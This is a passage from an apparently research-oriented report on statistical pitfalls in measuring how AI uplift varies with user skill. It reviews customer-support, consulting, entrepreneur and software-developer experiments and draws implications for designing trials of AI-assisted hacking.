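Random assignment makes the uplift at each skill level a causal effect of AI. Researchers didn't assign skill at random, however, so b3 can't be read as the effect of training someone. Experts may also be older, more persistent or better at using AI than novices, and any of these differences could change their uplift. A novice who took a hacking course would not necessarily get the uplift that the fitted line predicts for their new skill level.

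Adding AI-use skill to the regression can account for one such difference, provided the analysis also lets uplift vary with AI-use skill. Suppose uplift falls by 8 points for each standard deviation of hacking skill among people with equal AI-use skill, and rises by 6 points for each standard deviation of AI-use skill among people with equal hacking skill. If the two skills have a correlation of 0.5, a regression with hacking skill alone gives a slope of −8 + 0.5 × 6, or −5. Both slopes are correct, but they have different uses. The −5 slope describes how uplift varies with hacking skill among people as they are, so it is the right one for forecasts about today's attackers. The −8 slope comes closer to isolating the effect of hacking skill, although participants still differ in other ways.

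To find the effect of training itself, researchers would have to randomise training as well as access to AI. They would need four groups: one with neither, one with training only, one with AI only and one with both. Comparing the groups would show whether a course raises or lowers the gain from AI, but a course of a few days doesn't turn a beginner into an expert.

### When luck looks like levelling

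In many studies, each person works first without AI and then with it. Using the unaided result both as the measure of skill and as the baseline for uplift makes AI appear to help less skilled people more, even if everyone gains the same amount.

Suppose AI adds exactly 20 points for everyone and unaided scores have a reliability of 0.6. When people score 10 points above average without AI, about 6 of those points come from skill and 4 from luck. The luck doesn't carry over to new tasks with AI, so these people appear to gain only 16 points, while people who score 10 below average appear to gain 24. This regression to the mean creates a false slope of −0.4 points of uplift for each point of unaided score. In general, the false slope is −(1 − reliability).

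Noise in a separate pre-test therefore flattens a real gradient, while noise in a score that is also the baseline creates a false one. Researchers can avoid the false gradient by using some unaided tasks to measure skill and others to calculate uplift. They can also use a randomised control group and compare people with the same pre-test score who did and didn't get AI, because regression to the mean affects both groups equally.

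#### A test on radiologists

A medical study shows the size of this error. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's estimates. They measured the radiologists' error as the distance between the estimated and true probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, and gain as the reduction in that error with AI.

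Measuring skill and gain on the same cases made weaker radiologists seem to benefit more. Each additional point of unaided error went with 0.31 points of additional gain, and correcting for noise in the skill measure raised this to 0.36. When skill and gain were measured on separate cases, the slope was no longer distinguishable from zero. The correction made the false result larger because it assumes that noise can only flatten a slope.

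Experience didn't predict the gains either. Yu and colleagues compared radiologists with more and less than about six years of experience, chest specialists with others, and people who had used AI tools with people who hadn't. None of the comparisons showed a significant difference in overall gains. They also combined all three characteristics to predict who would benefit. The half of the radiologists predicted to gain more reduced their error by 0.07 points on average, and the other half by 0.09.

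Yet the radiologists seemed to differ in how much they gained. After adjusting for noise, the half with the largest gains improved by 0.47 points and the other half got worse by 0.36. The paper treats this gap of 0.83 as the most that a perfect predictor could have found. It also reports that the gap is highly significant, but the test means little, because sorting people by their own gains guarantees a difference. The margins of error in the experience comparison are also fairly wide. If the estimates for its two halves are independent, the real difference between them could be as large as about half the 0.83 gap.

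The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by about 17 points. This fits the simple model of an operator and an agent, which distinguishes rescuing from spoiling, since AI can also spoil a person's good judgement.

The study gives good reason to check that years of experience track skill before using them to measure it. It is weaker evidence about hacking. All the participants were radiologists, whereas a hacking trial may compare complete beginners with professionals, and a change in the AI's effect with skill is easier to detect across a wider range of skill. The AI system also only supplied probabilities and couldn't carry out any of the work.

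Radiologists who did better alone still tended to do better with AI, even though unaided skill didn't predict gains. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, similarly found that junior doctors with AI were less accurate than senior doctors with AI, but the difference was clear only after adjusting for scan type. A comparison of expert and novice hackers could likewise miss a difference between them if the experts choose harder targets.

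#### Predicting skill from the control group

Sometimes researchers have no pre-test but know each participant's age, job and education. They can use the control group to calculate how these characteristics relate to unaided results, then predict everyone's unaided result and group people by the prediction. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this can substantially bias the estimated effect for each group.

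A prediction fitted to the control group's results partly reflects those participants' luck. In a control group of 50, ten characteristics unrelated to performance will appear to explain about 20% of the variation in results. Predictions are therefore too high for controls who happened to do well and too low for those who happened to do badly. Predictions for participants with AI don't have this error, because their results weren't used to make the prediction.

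The bias is towards levelling, as an extreme case shows. Suppose AI adds 10 points for everyone and the characteristics have no real relation to results, but there are so many of them that the regression matches every control's result exactly. Controls are then grouped by their actual results, with averages of perhaps 30 in the lower half and 50 in the upper half. Participants with AI are grouped at random, so they average 50 in both halves. Uplift appears to be 20 points for the less skilled and zero for the more skilled, although the true uplift is 10 for both.

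One remedy is to predict each control participant's result using only the other controls. Another is to base the prediction on data from people outside the trial. A short hacking test taken before assignment would avoid the problem and probably measure skill better than age and education do.

### Grouping people by their results with AI

Another mistake is to judge skill from results that AI has already affected. Suppose four people score 10, 20, 30 and 40 without AI and 50, 20, 30 and 40 with it, and that luck plays no part in these scores. Only the weakest person gained, by 40 points.

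Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40 without AI, and 20, 30, 40 and 50 with AI. Comparing scores of equal rank shows a gain of 10 points at every rank, although nobody gained 10 points. At the lowest rank, this compares the first person's score without AI to the second person's score with AI.

Splitting the four people in half by their results with AI gives yet another answer. The stronger half contains the person who rose from 10 to 50 and the person who stayed at 40, so its average gain is 20, while the weaker half gained nothing.

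| How the analysis compares people | Weaker half's average gain | Stronger half's average gain | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by results without AI | 20 | 0 | Levelling |
| Equal ranks | 10 | 10 | No gradient |
| Grouped by results with AI | 0 | 20 | Amplification |

Only the first row shows how gains vary with prior skill. The comparison of ranks, which statisticians call a quantile treatment effect, describes how the whole set of scores changed, but it describes individual gains only if AI leaves everyone in the same order.

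In an ordinary trial, different people work with and without AI, so researchers see only two sorted lists of scores. If AI had added 10 points to everyone's score, the lists would look the same as they do here. Researchers can tell these cases apart with a pre-test, which shows who was weak before using AI. Without one, comparing the best performers in each group can't show whether AI helped experts or turned some novices into top performers. The same problem arises when everyone in a competition uses AI and researchers treat the final ranking as a measure of skill.

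### Floors, ceilings and scales

Tasks that are too easy or too hard can produce either pattern. Suppose a trial has ten tasks and an expert solves nine of them alone. If the expert could solve 14 tasks from a longer set with AI, the trial records a gain of one instead of five, and novices' gains may look larger by comparison than they are. If the tasks are too hard, novices may fail all of them with or without AI, even though AI gets them much further through each one. The trial then records zero uplift for novices, and any gain for experts looks like amplification.

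Researchers can reduce both problems by using tasks that vary widely in difficulty and testing them on novices and experts before the trial. They can also record how many steps each person completes, so that partial progress counts. Completion times can reveal gains among people who already solve every task, although the effect on time may vary with skill differently from the effect on success. The pre-test needs the same range of difficulty, because it can't distinguish competent professionals from exceptional ones if they all get full marks.

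A gradient can also reverse when the effect is measured as a ratio instead of in percentage points, as in the earlier amplification example, so researchers should choose the main scale before they see the results.

### Looking for the people who gain most

Researchers often know more about participants than their skill, and may want to find out which characteristics predict uplift. If they test 20 independent characteristics one at a time at the usual 5% threshold, and none of them predicts uplift, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that medical journals address this problem by requiring researchers to name their subgroups in advance, but that this can waste useful data. Researchers can search more systematically with machine learning, although it needs a lot of data to work well.

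A causal forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits participants by characteristics such as skill or age to find groups with different uplift. Analysts can use some participants to choose a tree's groups and others to estimate the uplift in each group, to avoid mistaking chance for a real difference.

With 100 participants, that might leave 50 for estimating uplift in four groups, or about six with AI and six without it in each. If results have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of each group's uplift estimate is about 14 points. Averaging many trees makes the predictions more stable but doesn't add participants. A causal forest is unlikely to reveal anything dependable with 50 people, and with 200 it could suggest ideas for another trial but probably not establish how uplift varies with skill.

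Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a less ambitious goal, which is to estimate uplift for a few broad groups. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the participants at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to train any machine learning method to predict uplift from personal characteristics.
3. Sort the other half by predicted uplift, and compare people with and without AI in each resulting group.
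4. Repeat with many random divisions, and report the median estimates with wider margins of error to allow for the divisions.

Sorted group effects are the average effects in groups of people sorted by the uplift a machine learning method predicts for them. Researchers can then check whether the people who gained most had higher or lower skill than those who gained least. The group estimates remain valid even if the method predicts badly, because they rest on random assignment. Bad predictions produce groups with similar uplift.

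Imai and Li (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, divide the participants into several parts and use each in turn as test data, so that everyone contributes to the final estimates. They also provide tests of whether uplift differs between the groups and whether it follows the predicted order. Their theory assumes large samples, but the tests did reasonably well on small ones in their simulations. They warn that machine learning can still miss real differences when a study has few people and many characteristics.

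A small hacking trial can support about two sorted groups at most. If every participant contributes to the estimates, the standard error of uplift in each group would be about 10 points in a trial of 50 people, 7 in a trial of 100 and 5 in a trial of 200, again assuming a standard deviation of 25. Even these trials would detect only large differences between the groups. When the question is about skill and the trial has a good pre-test, the simple regression is usually better because it doesn't use any of the data to search for the characteristic that matters.

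Hierarchical Bayesian pooling estimates uplift for several groups together and pulls each estimate towards the overall pattern, pulling noisier estimates more strongly. Suppose average uplift is 15 points, true uplift varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10, and the estimate for a small group of experts is 40 with a standard error of 15. Pooling keeps 10² / (10² + 15²), or about 31%, of that estimate's distance from the average, so the estimate falls from 40 to about 23. With a standard error of 5, pooling would keep 80% of the distance and the estimate would fall to 35.

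Pulling each group's estimated effect towards a shared average prevents a handful of lucky experts from dominating the result, but it can hide real amplification if experts are few. A better model for this question pulls each estimate towards a line that can rise or fall with skill.

Pooling is probably the most useful of these methods with 50 to 200 participants, particularly when each person attempts several tasks. The model can then distinguish task difficulty from participant skill, as item response theory does. But if 100 people attempt eight tasks each, the sample is still 100 people, and the additional attempts can't fully make up for having few experts. With only three skill groups, it is also hard to estimate how much true uplift varies between them, so the estimate depends heavily on researchers' assumptions. At 50 participants, those assumptions may matter as much as the trial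 results, so researchers should report how the gradient changes under different assumptions.

### When novices and experts take part under different conditions

Even a careful analysis can give the wrong gradient if the trial treats people of different skill levels differently. For example, the AI system may change during the trial. A practitioner on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model refused more requests after an update and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If experts take longer to recruit and mostly take part after such an update, their lower uplift could be due to the changed model rather than their skill. Recruiting people of every skill level throughout the trial would prevent this, even when the developer won't keep an old version available.

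People in the control group may also use AI secretly. One practitioner expected more cheating than in drug trials, where patients who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere. If AI adds 30 points for everyone but three in ten experts in the control group use it anyway, the measured uplift for experts falls to 21. If no novices cheat, their uplift stays at 30, and AI wrongly appears to help novices more than experts. Supervision, restricted computers and a chance to admit to cheating without penalty can all help.

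Researchers can't recruit criminals or foreign intelligence officers, so they use students and security professionals. Students typically represent novice criminals, and professionals represent expert ones. The benefit from AI agents could change with skill differently among real attackers than it does among these participants, because real attackers may have more time, stronger motives or colleagues to ask for help.

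Finally, people get better at using AI. A practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people can use a system now with how well they might use it after a few years of practice. With practice, the gradient could change in either direction, depending on whether novices or experts learn faster. A trial could examine part of this by giving half the AI group at each skill level several weeks of practice with the agent before the test, then comparing the gradients in the two halves.

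## Workplace experiments in customer support and consulting

Customer support companies record how quickly each worker handles customers and how many problems they solve, so researchers can measure skill from months of ordinary work before an AI tool is introduced. This is much harder to do with hackers. Early studies of office work mostly found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers, but a later experiment with small business owners found that it widened the gap.

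### A support tool that learned from the best workers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers, most of them outside the United States, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. The workers' company introduced a chatbot assistant based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies and technical documents. Workers could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

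Workers on the same team got the tool at different times because the developer could train only a few at a time. The researchers compared each worker's results before and after access. To account for changes over time, they used workers who didn't yet have the tool as a comparison group. Access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%, from an average of just under 2. Workers finished chats faster and handled more at once.

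The researchers measured skill by ranking workers each month on speed, the share of problems they resolved and customer satisfaction. They averaged the three rankings, then averaged the result over three months. With the tool, the lowest fifth resolved about 0.5 more problems per hour, a gain of 36%. The highest fifth showed no significant change. They handled slightly more chats per hour, but resolved a slightly smaller share of them and left customers a little less satisfied.

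The developer gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training the tool, so weaker workers may have gained by borrowing their colleagues' methods. The chats fit this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored the similarity of weak and strong workers' messages on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The score was 0.55 among workers without the tool and 0.61 among those with it. That is a fairly large shift, since even a strong worker's own messages from before and after access scored only 0.67. But customers' questions may also have changed, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

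Workers who had used the tool for several months kept some of their gains during outages, finishing chats faster than they had before getting it. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that some workers had learned from the tool rather than only copying its replies.

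The tool also helped workers most on the topics they had the least experience with. Among topics that were equally common overall, it shortened chats by about 15% on those a worker had seen least and 10% on those they had seen most. A worker who benefited like an expert on familiar topics could therefore still benefit like a novice on unfamiliar ones.

### Could luck or a ceiling explain the result?

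Workers who do badly before getting AI will tend to improve anyway through regression to the mean. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting the results of the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of workers. All three groups improved after getting access, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the strongest third had fallen back. But this check can miss regression to the mean, because if the tool helped everyone equally, the strongest workers could lose some of their earlier luck and still improve overall.

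Length of service is better evidence than past performance because it isn't affected by a lucky month. With the tool, workers with less than a month in the job resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year showed no measurable gain. Workers who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a level that took others eight to ten months. The most experienced workers also had small losses in quality, which makes it less likely that the losses among top performers were only a return to average after a lucky period.

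A performance ceiling is also unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Workers who started with the tool averaged more than three problems per hour after five months, so there was room to improve on experienced workers' usual pace. The share of problems resolved can't exceed 100%, and it averaged 82% before the tool arrived. That limit could restrict top performers' gains on this measure, but it couldn't cause their results to fall.

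Managers chose who got the tool first, and they tended to choose stronger workers. Comparing each worker with their own earlier results controls for lasting differences between workers, but not for every effect of the managers' choices. The company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 people, which found a similar average gain but was too small to show much about how the gain varied with skill.

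### A randomised trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave about half of 5,940 support workers an assistant, based on its Qwen models, that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers with access identified problems 8.2% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days.

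The researchers divided workers into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the trial. The middle columns of this table show how ratings changed among workers who got the assistant:

| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Rating before | Rating during trial | Change | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 2.88 | 3.14 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
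| Middle | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Regression to the mean may explain part of this apparent extreme levelling, with its large gain at the bottom and loss at the top. The estimated effects are close to the simple changes over time, which include regression to the mean. Comparing workers with and without AI within each fifth would remove this problem, because AI access was randomly assigned. Ni and colleagues describe a regression that allows for daily changes shared by all workers but not for a separate trend in each fifth, and they don't report how ratings changed in each fifth of the control group.

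By a rough calculation, luck in the pre-trial ratings could explain nearly all of the top fifth's 0.16-point fall, but probably not all of the lowest fifth's 0.8-point gain. Workers had about 40 ratings each before the trial, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a worker's average had a standard error of nearly 0.3. An error of that size could make the top fifth's average fall by roughly 0.15 points without any AI, and the lowest fifth's rise by about 0.2. Luck could explain more than 0.2 points of the lowest fifth's gain, however, because workers with few ratings are more likely to land in an extreme fifth.

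Results on speed are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers grouped workers by ratings. AI access shortened chats by 5.9% in the lowest fifth and had no significant effect in the highest, which supports levelling. But the time taken to identify a problem fell most in the second and middle fifths, by about 11%, compared with 6.6% in the lowest and 4.0% in the highest.

The top fifth's customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these workers divided their attention between chats. Support workers at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant appeared to spend longer away from each chat and reply more slowly later in the conversation. Over-reliance seems a less likely cause, since the top fifth used the assistant in 18% of chats and the lowest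 fifth in 39%.

Even the top performers in this trial were fairly new, because the company included only people with less than a year in the job. The trial therefore compares stronger and weaker beginners and can't show what happens to someone with ten years of experience.

### Consultants inside and outside GPT-4's abilities

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4 (released by OpenAI in March 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as developing ideas for a product and planning its launch. Compared with those working without AI, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40%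 higher.

The researchers first measured every consultant's skill with a baseline task done without AI. With AI, consultants in the lower half improved on their own baseline scores by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. This is one of the best-known findings that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, but regression to the mean may have exaggerated the difference because the same baseline score was used to measure both skill and gain.

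If the lower half averaged 4 out of 10 on the baseline task and the upper half 6, gains of 43% and 17% would take them to about 5.7 and 7.0, shrinking the gap from 2 points to 1.3. The gap would shrink by just as much if AI helped everyone equally but luck accounted for 35% of the variation in baseline scores. Percentages also exaggerate the difference between the two groups' gains. In this example, a gain of 1.4 points for everyone would be 35% for the lower half and 23% for the upper half.

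These scores are invented, and the true share of luck may be smaller. The trial had a control group, so comparing consultants with and without AI within each half is possible and would be more convincing. Even then, scores could have levelled because most people handed in something close to GPT-4's own answer, rather than because they learned from it.

Other consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4. They had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Business Data Solutions' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that 84.5% of people without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. At least 19 in every 100 consultants would therefore have solved the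 problem alone but failed with AI.

A task like this can also produce levelling by making strong consultants worse. A misleading answer from the AI can only hurt people who would have succeeded without it, so if everyone accepted the mistake, the gap between strong and weak consultants would disappear. The overall accuracy figures can't show whether this happened, since stronger consultants may also have been better at noticing the mistake.

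### Business owners who gained or lost from the same advice

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found amplification among 640 small business owners in Kenya. In 2023 the researchers randomly gave half the owners a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. Owners could ask the adviser about anything, from pests on a maize farm to customers who didn't pay. The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one measure of performance.

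Access to the adviser hardly changed average performance, but it lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations, equivalent to about 8% of revenue or profit, in the half of the sample whose businesses had been doing worse before the experiment. Performance rose by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, in the half that had been doing better. The difference between the two effects was 0.27 standard deviations (p ≈ 0.01).

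After Otis and colleagues corrected for having tested several effects, the lower half's loss and the difference in the adviser's effect between the two halves remained significant at the 5% level. The upper half's gain was not significant at that level even before the correction. The evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped the better businesses. The results were also weaker on a scale similar to a logarithm, which the researchers argue is unsuitable because it gives too much weight to differences between businesses that earn almost nothing.

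Regression to the mean can't easily explain this result, because the researchers compared owners with and without the adviser within each half. Using ratios instead of percentage points wouldn't reverse the result, because the two groups' estimated effects have opposite signs.

The researchers first looked for an explanation in the chats, but stronger and weaker owners asked similar numbers of questions on similar topics and received similar advice. A machine learning model given only an owner's questions could not predict better than chance whether the owner was in the stronger or weaker half. The two groups used the advice differently. Weaker owners with the adviser were 11.8 percentage points more likely than similar owners without it to mention advertising or cutting prices. Stronger owners described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories at an internet café.

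*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that stronger owners were better at judging which suggestions suited their business. In an invented example, half of an adviser's ideas raise profit by 10% and the other half lower it by 10%. An owner who picks a good idea 80% of the time gains 6% on average, while one who picks a good idea 30% of the time loses 4%. If every idea were good, both would gain 10% regardless of their judgement.

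This explanation is plausible but less certain than the performance results, because the researchers developed it after seeing those results. A February 2024 version of the paper attributed weaker owners' losses to asking for help with harder problems, but the researchers dropped that explanation after further analysis. Past performance is also an imperfect measure of judgement. A more profitable business may have had the money to carry out a good idea, while price cuts were one of the few changes a struggling owner could afford.

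### Why the studies disagree

Otis and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments on generative AI at work, which consistently found that weaker performers gained most. They attribute the difference to the tasks. A support worker has a specific customer problem to solve in each chat and can often send a suggested reply unchanged, but a business owner has to decide which problem to work on, choose among many suggestions and carry one out.

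This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, although the studies differ in how they measured skill and how well they accounted for luck. The Kenyan trial had the cleanest comparison between stronger and weaker participants, and it found amplification. The customer support results for new and experienced workers are still good evidence of levelling, even if the estimated gains by skill group are somewhat too large. The consulting figures are weaker evidence because no one has yet separated the effect of AI from regression to the mean.

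Pooling many studies doesn't necessarily show whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That finding is important for deciding when to use AI, but it doesn't compare gains across skill levels. A meta-analysis that did so would also need to exclude or correct studies that don't guard against regression to the mean, or it could repeat their shared error in a very precise but biased estimate.

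### What carries over to hacking

Support work is unusually well suited to using AI to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, two topics made up half of all chats and 16 topics made up more than 90%. The developer also had a large collection of past chats, labelled by how well they had gone. An AI system can learn what good workers do from these chats and pass it on to weaker ones.

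Some hacking tasks offer similar material, since people often publish solutions to CTF exercises and well-known weaknesses have public descriptions. An AI system may therefore give a novice much of what an expert would know. A real intrusion is less likely to match an earlier example, because the target may have an unusual arrangement of systems and successful attackers rarely publish what they did. On the least familiar parts of an intrusion, skilled people may keep more of their advantage than experienced support workers did.

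A single mistake can also do more harm in an attack chain than in a set of consulting tasks. If AI improves 17 of a consultant's 18 tasks and ruins the other, the consultant's average score will probably rise. In an attack chain of 18 steps, one ruined step can cancel the benefit of the other 17 unless the operator notices and fixes it.

Choosing a way into a network is more like the Kenyan owners' problem than like answering a customer, because many of the options don't work. But a hacker can often test an idea in minutes, whereas an owner may need weeks to learn that a price cut has failed. Quick feedback should make poor judgement matter less, at least when a failed attempt doesn't alert the defenders.

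Novice hackers also differ from weak business owners because they often complete almost no tasks without help. A trial can't record fewer than zero completed tasks, so bad advice that wastes a novice's time may appear as no effect. A professional who follows the same advice could fail a task they would otherwise have solved. Hacking trials may therefore miss the kind of harm to novices that would show up in revenue or customer ratings in a workplace experiment.

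These studies differ most from the cyber trials in that they tested AI systems that gave advice, while an agent carries out the work. The support workers studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed only 38% of suggestions on average, and those at Alibaba used the assistant in about 22% of chats, which limited how much the AI could help or harm their work. An agent can take hundreds of actions without approval for each one, so results depend more on its ability and less on the operator's willingness to follow advice.

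An agent could weaken the mechanism behind the Kenyan result if it generates ideas, tries them and discards the failures, because a novice would no longer have to choose among them. Judgement would still matter for decisions the agent leaves to the operator, such as which target to attack or when to abandon an approach. The workplace results can't show how much those decisions contribute, because no participant could hand over the whole task.

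The models used, GPT-3, GPT-4 and the Qwen models of early 2024, were also far less capable than those of late 2026, and a problem designed to defeat GPT-4 may be easy for a current model. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the consulting tasks that AI did well, where even weak users benefit. But people may check a system less carefully when it is usually right, which would make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

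The Alibaba trial suggests a drawback to supervising many hacking agents at once that better models may not remove. The expert has to divide attention among the agents, much as the support workers did among their chats. If switching between tasks makes experts miss problems they would normally notice, running more agents could make each attempt less likely to succeed, even as the total number of successes rises.

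## Workplace experiments in software development

Software development is closer to hacking than customer support or consulting is. Developers and hackers both read unfamiliar code, run commands and work out why something failed, and the same AI agents can do both kinds of work. Developers also took up AI early, so researchers have studied both older completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as a developer types, and newer coding agents, which edit files, run the program, read the errors and try again.

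Some studies suggest that completion tools help less experienced developers most, while experienced developers make better use of agents. If so, the move to agents may have changed AI's effect from narrowing skill gaps to widening them. But the studies differ in design as well as in the tools they cover. Some randomly assigned access to AI. Others compare firms that adopted it at different times, which works only if the firms' outcomes would otherwise have followed similar trends. The rest compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, or compare users with one another, and these people may differ in many other ways.

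### Code completion at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised experiments with GitHub Copilot, which at the time only completed code. Microsoft offered it to about half of 1,746 developers from September 2022, and the consulting firm Accenture offered it to 61% of 320 developers from July 2023. An electronics manufacturer gave it to all 3,054 of its developers but randomised the dates, so some teams got it six weeks before others.

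Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after reminders in February 2023. Developers who chose to use Copilot may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, so instead of comparing these two groups, the researchers used the random offer to estimate Copilot's effect on developers who used it because they were offered it. In its simplest form, the calculation divides the difference in results between developers who were offered Copilot and those who weren't by the difference in their use of it. For example, if the group offered Copilot completes 4% more work, and 40% of that group uses it while nobody in the other group does, the estimated effect on users is 10%.

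Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26%. A pull request is a bundle of changes that a developer submits for review, so it roughly corresponds to a finished task. The 95% confidence interval, about 6% to 46%, is wide for a study of nearly 5,000 people because output varied greatly from week to week and the control groups soon got Copilot too.

Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels. The table shows the estimated gain in pull requests for developers below and above the median on each measure.

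| Measure | Gain below the median | Gain above the median | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at Microsoft | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Output before the experiment | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

All three comparisons point towards levelling, but none is precise. When developers are compared by time at Microsoft, the newer ones gained 26 percentage points more than the longer-serving ones. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 41 points, so the newer developers' true gain might be anywhere from 15 points less to 67 points more.

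Cui and colleagues found a clearer difference in a simpler analysis, which compared everyone Microsoft had invited to use Copilot with everyone it hadn't over the first 29 weeks, whether or not they used it. The invitation raised pull requests by 15% among newer developers and lowered them by 5% among longer-serving ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The researchers caution that newer developers may simply have used Copilot more. But lower use could only shrink a gain, not turn it into a loss, so either Copilot slowed some longer-serving developers down or the 5% fall is partly due to chance. The main analysis, which covers a longer period, found a 13% gain for longer-serving developers. The experiment therefore supports levelling but leaves its size very uncertain.

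Time at Microsoft is also a rough measure of skill. The median was between two and four years, so a developer with 20 years' experience elsewhere counted as new if Microsoft had hired them recently. Copilot may have helped people who didn't yet know the company's code, some of whom were probably excellent programmers.

### Experienced developers on code they knew well

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with only expert developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

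This figure applies to AI tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor. It also can't show how results change with skill, because the trial had no novices. The developers had plenty of domain skill, but their skill at using AI varied. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so more than half were learning the editor while doing the tasks.

The developers also knew their own code extremely well, which is a separate advantage from programming skill. Someone who has maintained a project for five years may fix a fault faster than they can explain it to an AI system. An expert hacker rarely knows a target that well, and is more like an expert developer working on an unfamiliar project. A skilled hacker might therefore have benefited from the same early-2025 tools that slowed these developers down.

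METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. In the first trial, AI had lengthened the returning developers' tasks by an estimated 19%. Both new estimates are consistent with no effect, with intervals from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

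The researchers think the true gains were larger than the trial measured, because it had lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

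The first trial had the same problem to some degree. One of its developers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they hadn't wanted to risk having to work without AI on tasks that felt important or daunting. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial measures a saving of 10%, although the average across all ten is 35%.

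This could also distort estimates of how AI's benefit varies with skill. If experts withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most and novices submit everything, the trial will overstate how much AI narrows the gap between them. Researchers running hacking trials usually set the tasks themselves, which removes that problem. But professionals who rely on agents may still refuse to join if they might be put in the control group, which would leave the experts with the least to gain.

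METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both difficulties. Everyone did the same task with a randomly assigned Anthropic model. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The design measures the gain from a better model, not the gain from having AI at all. Applied to hacking, it could still show whether novices or experts benefit more from each new release.

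### Completion tools and agents compared by one method

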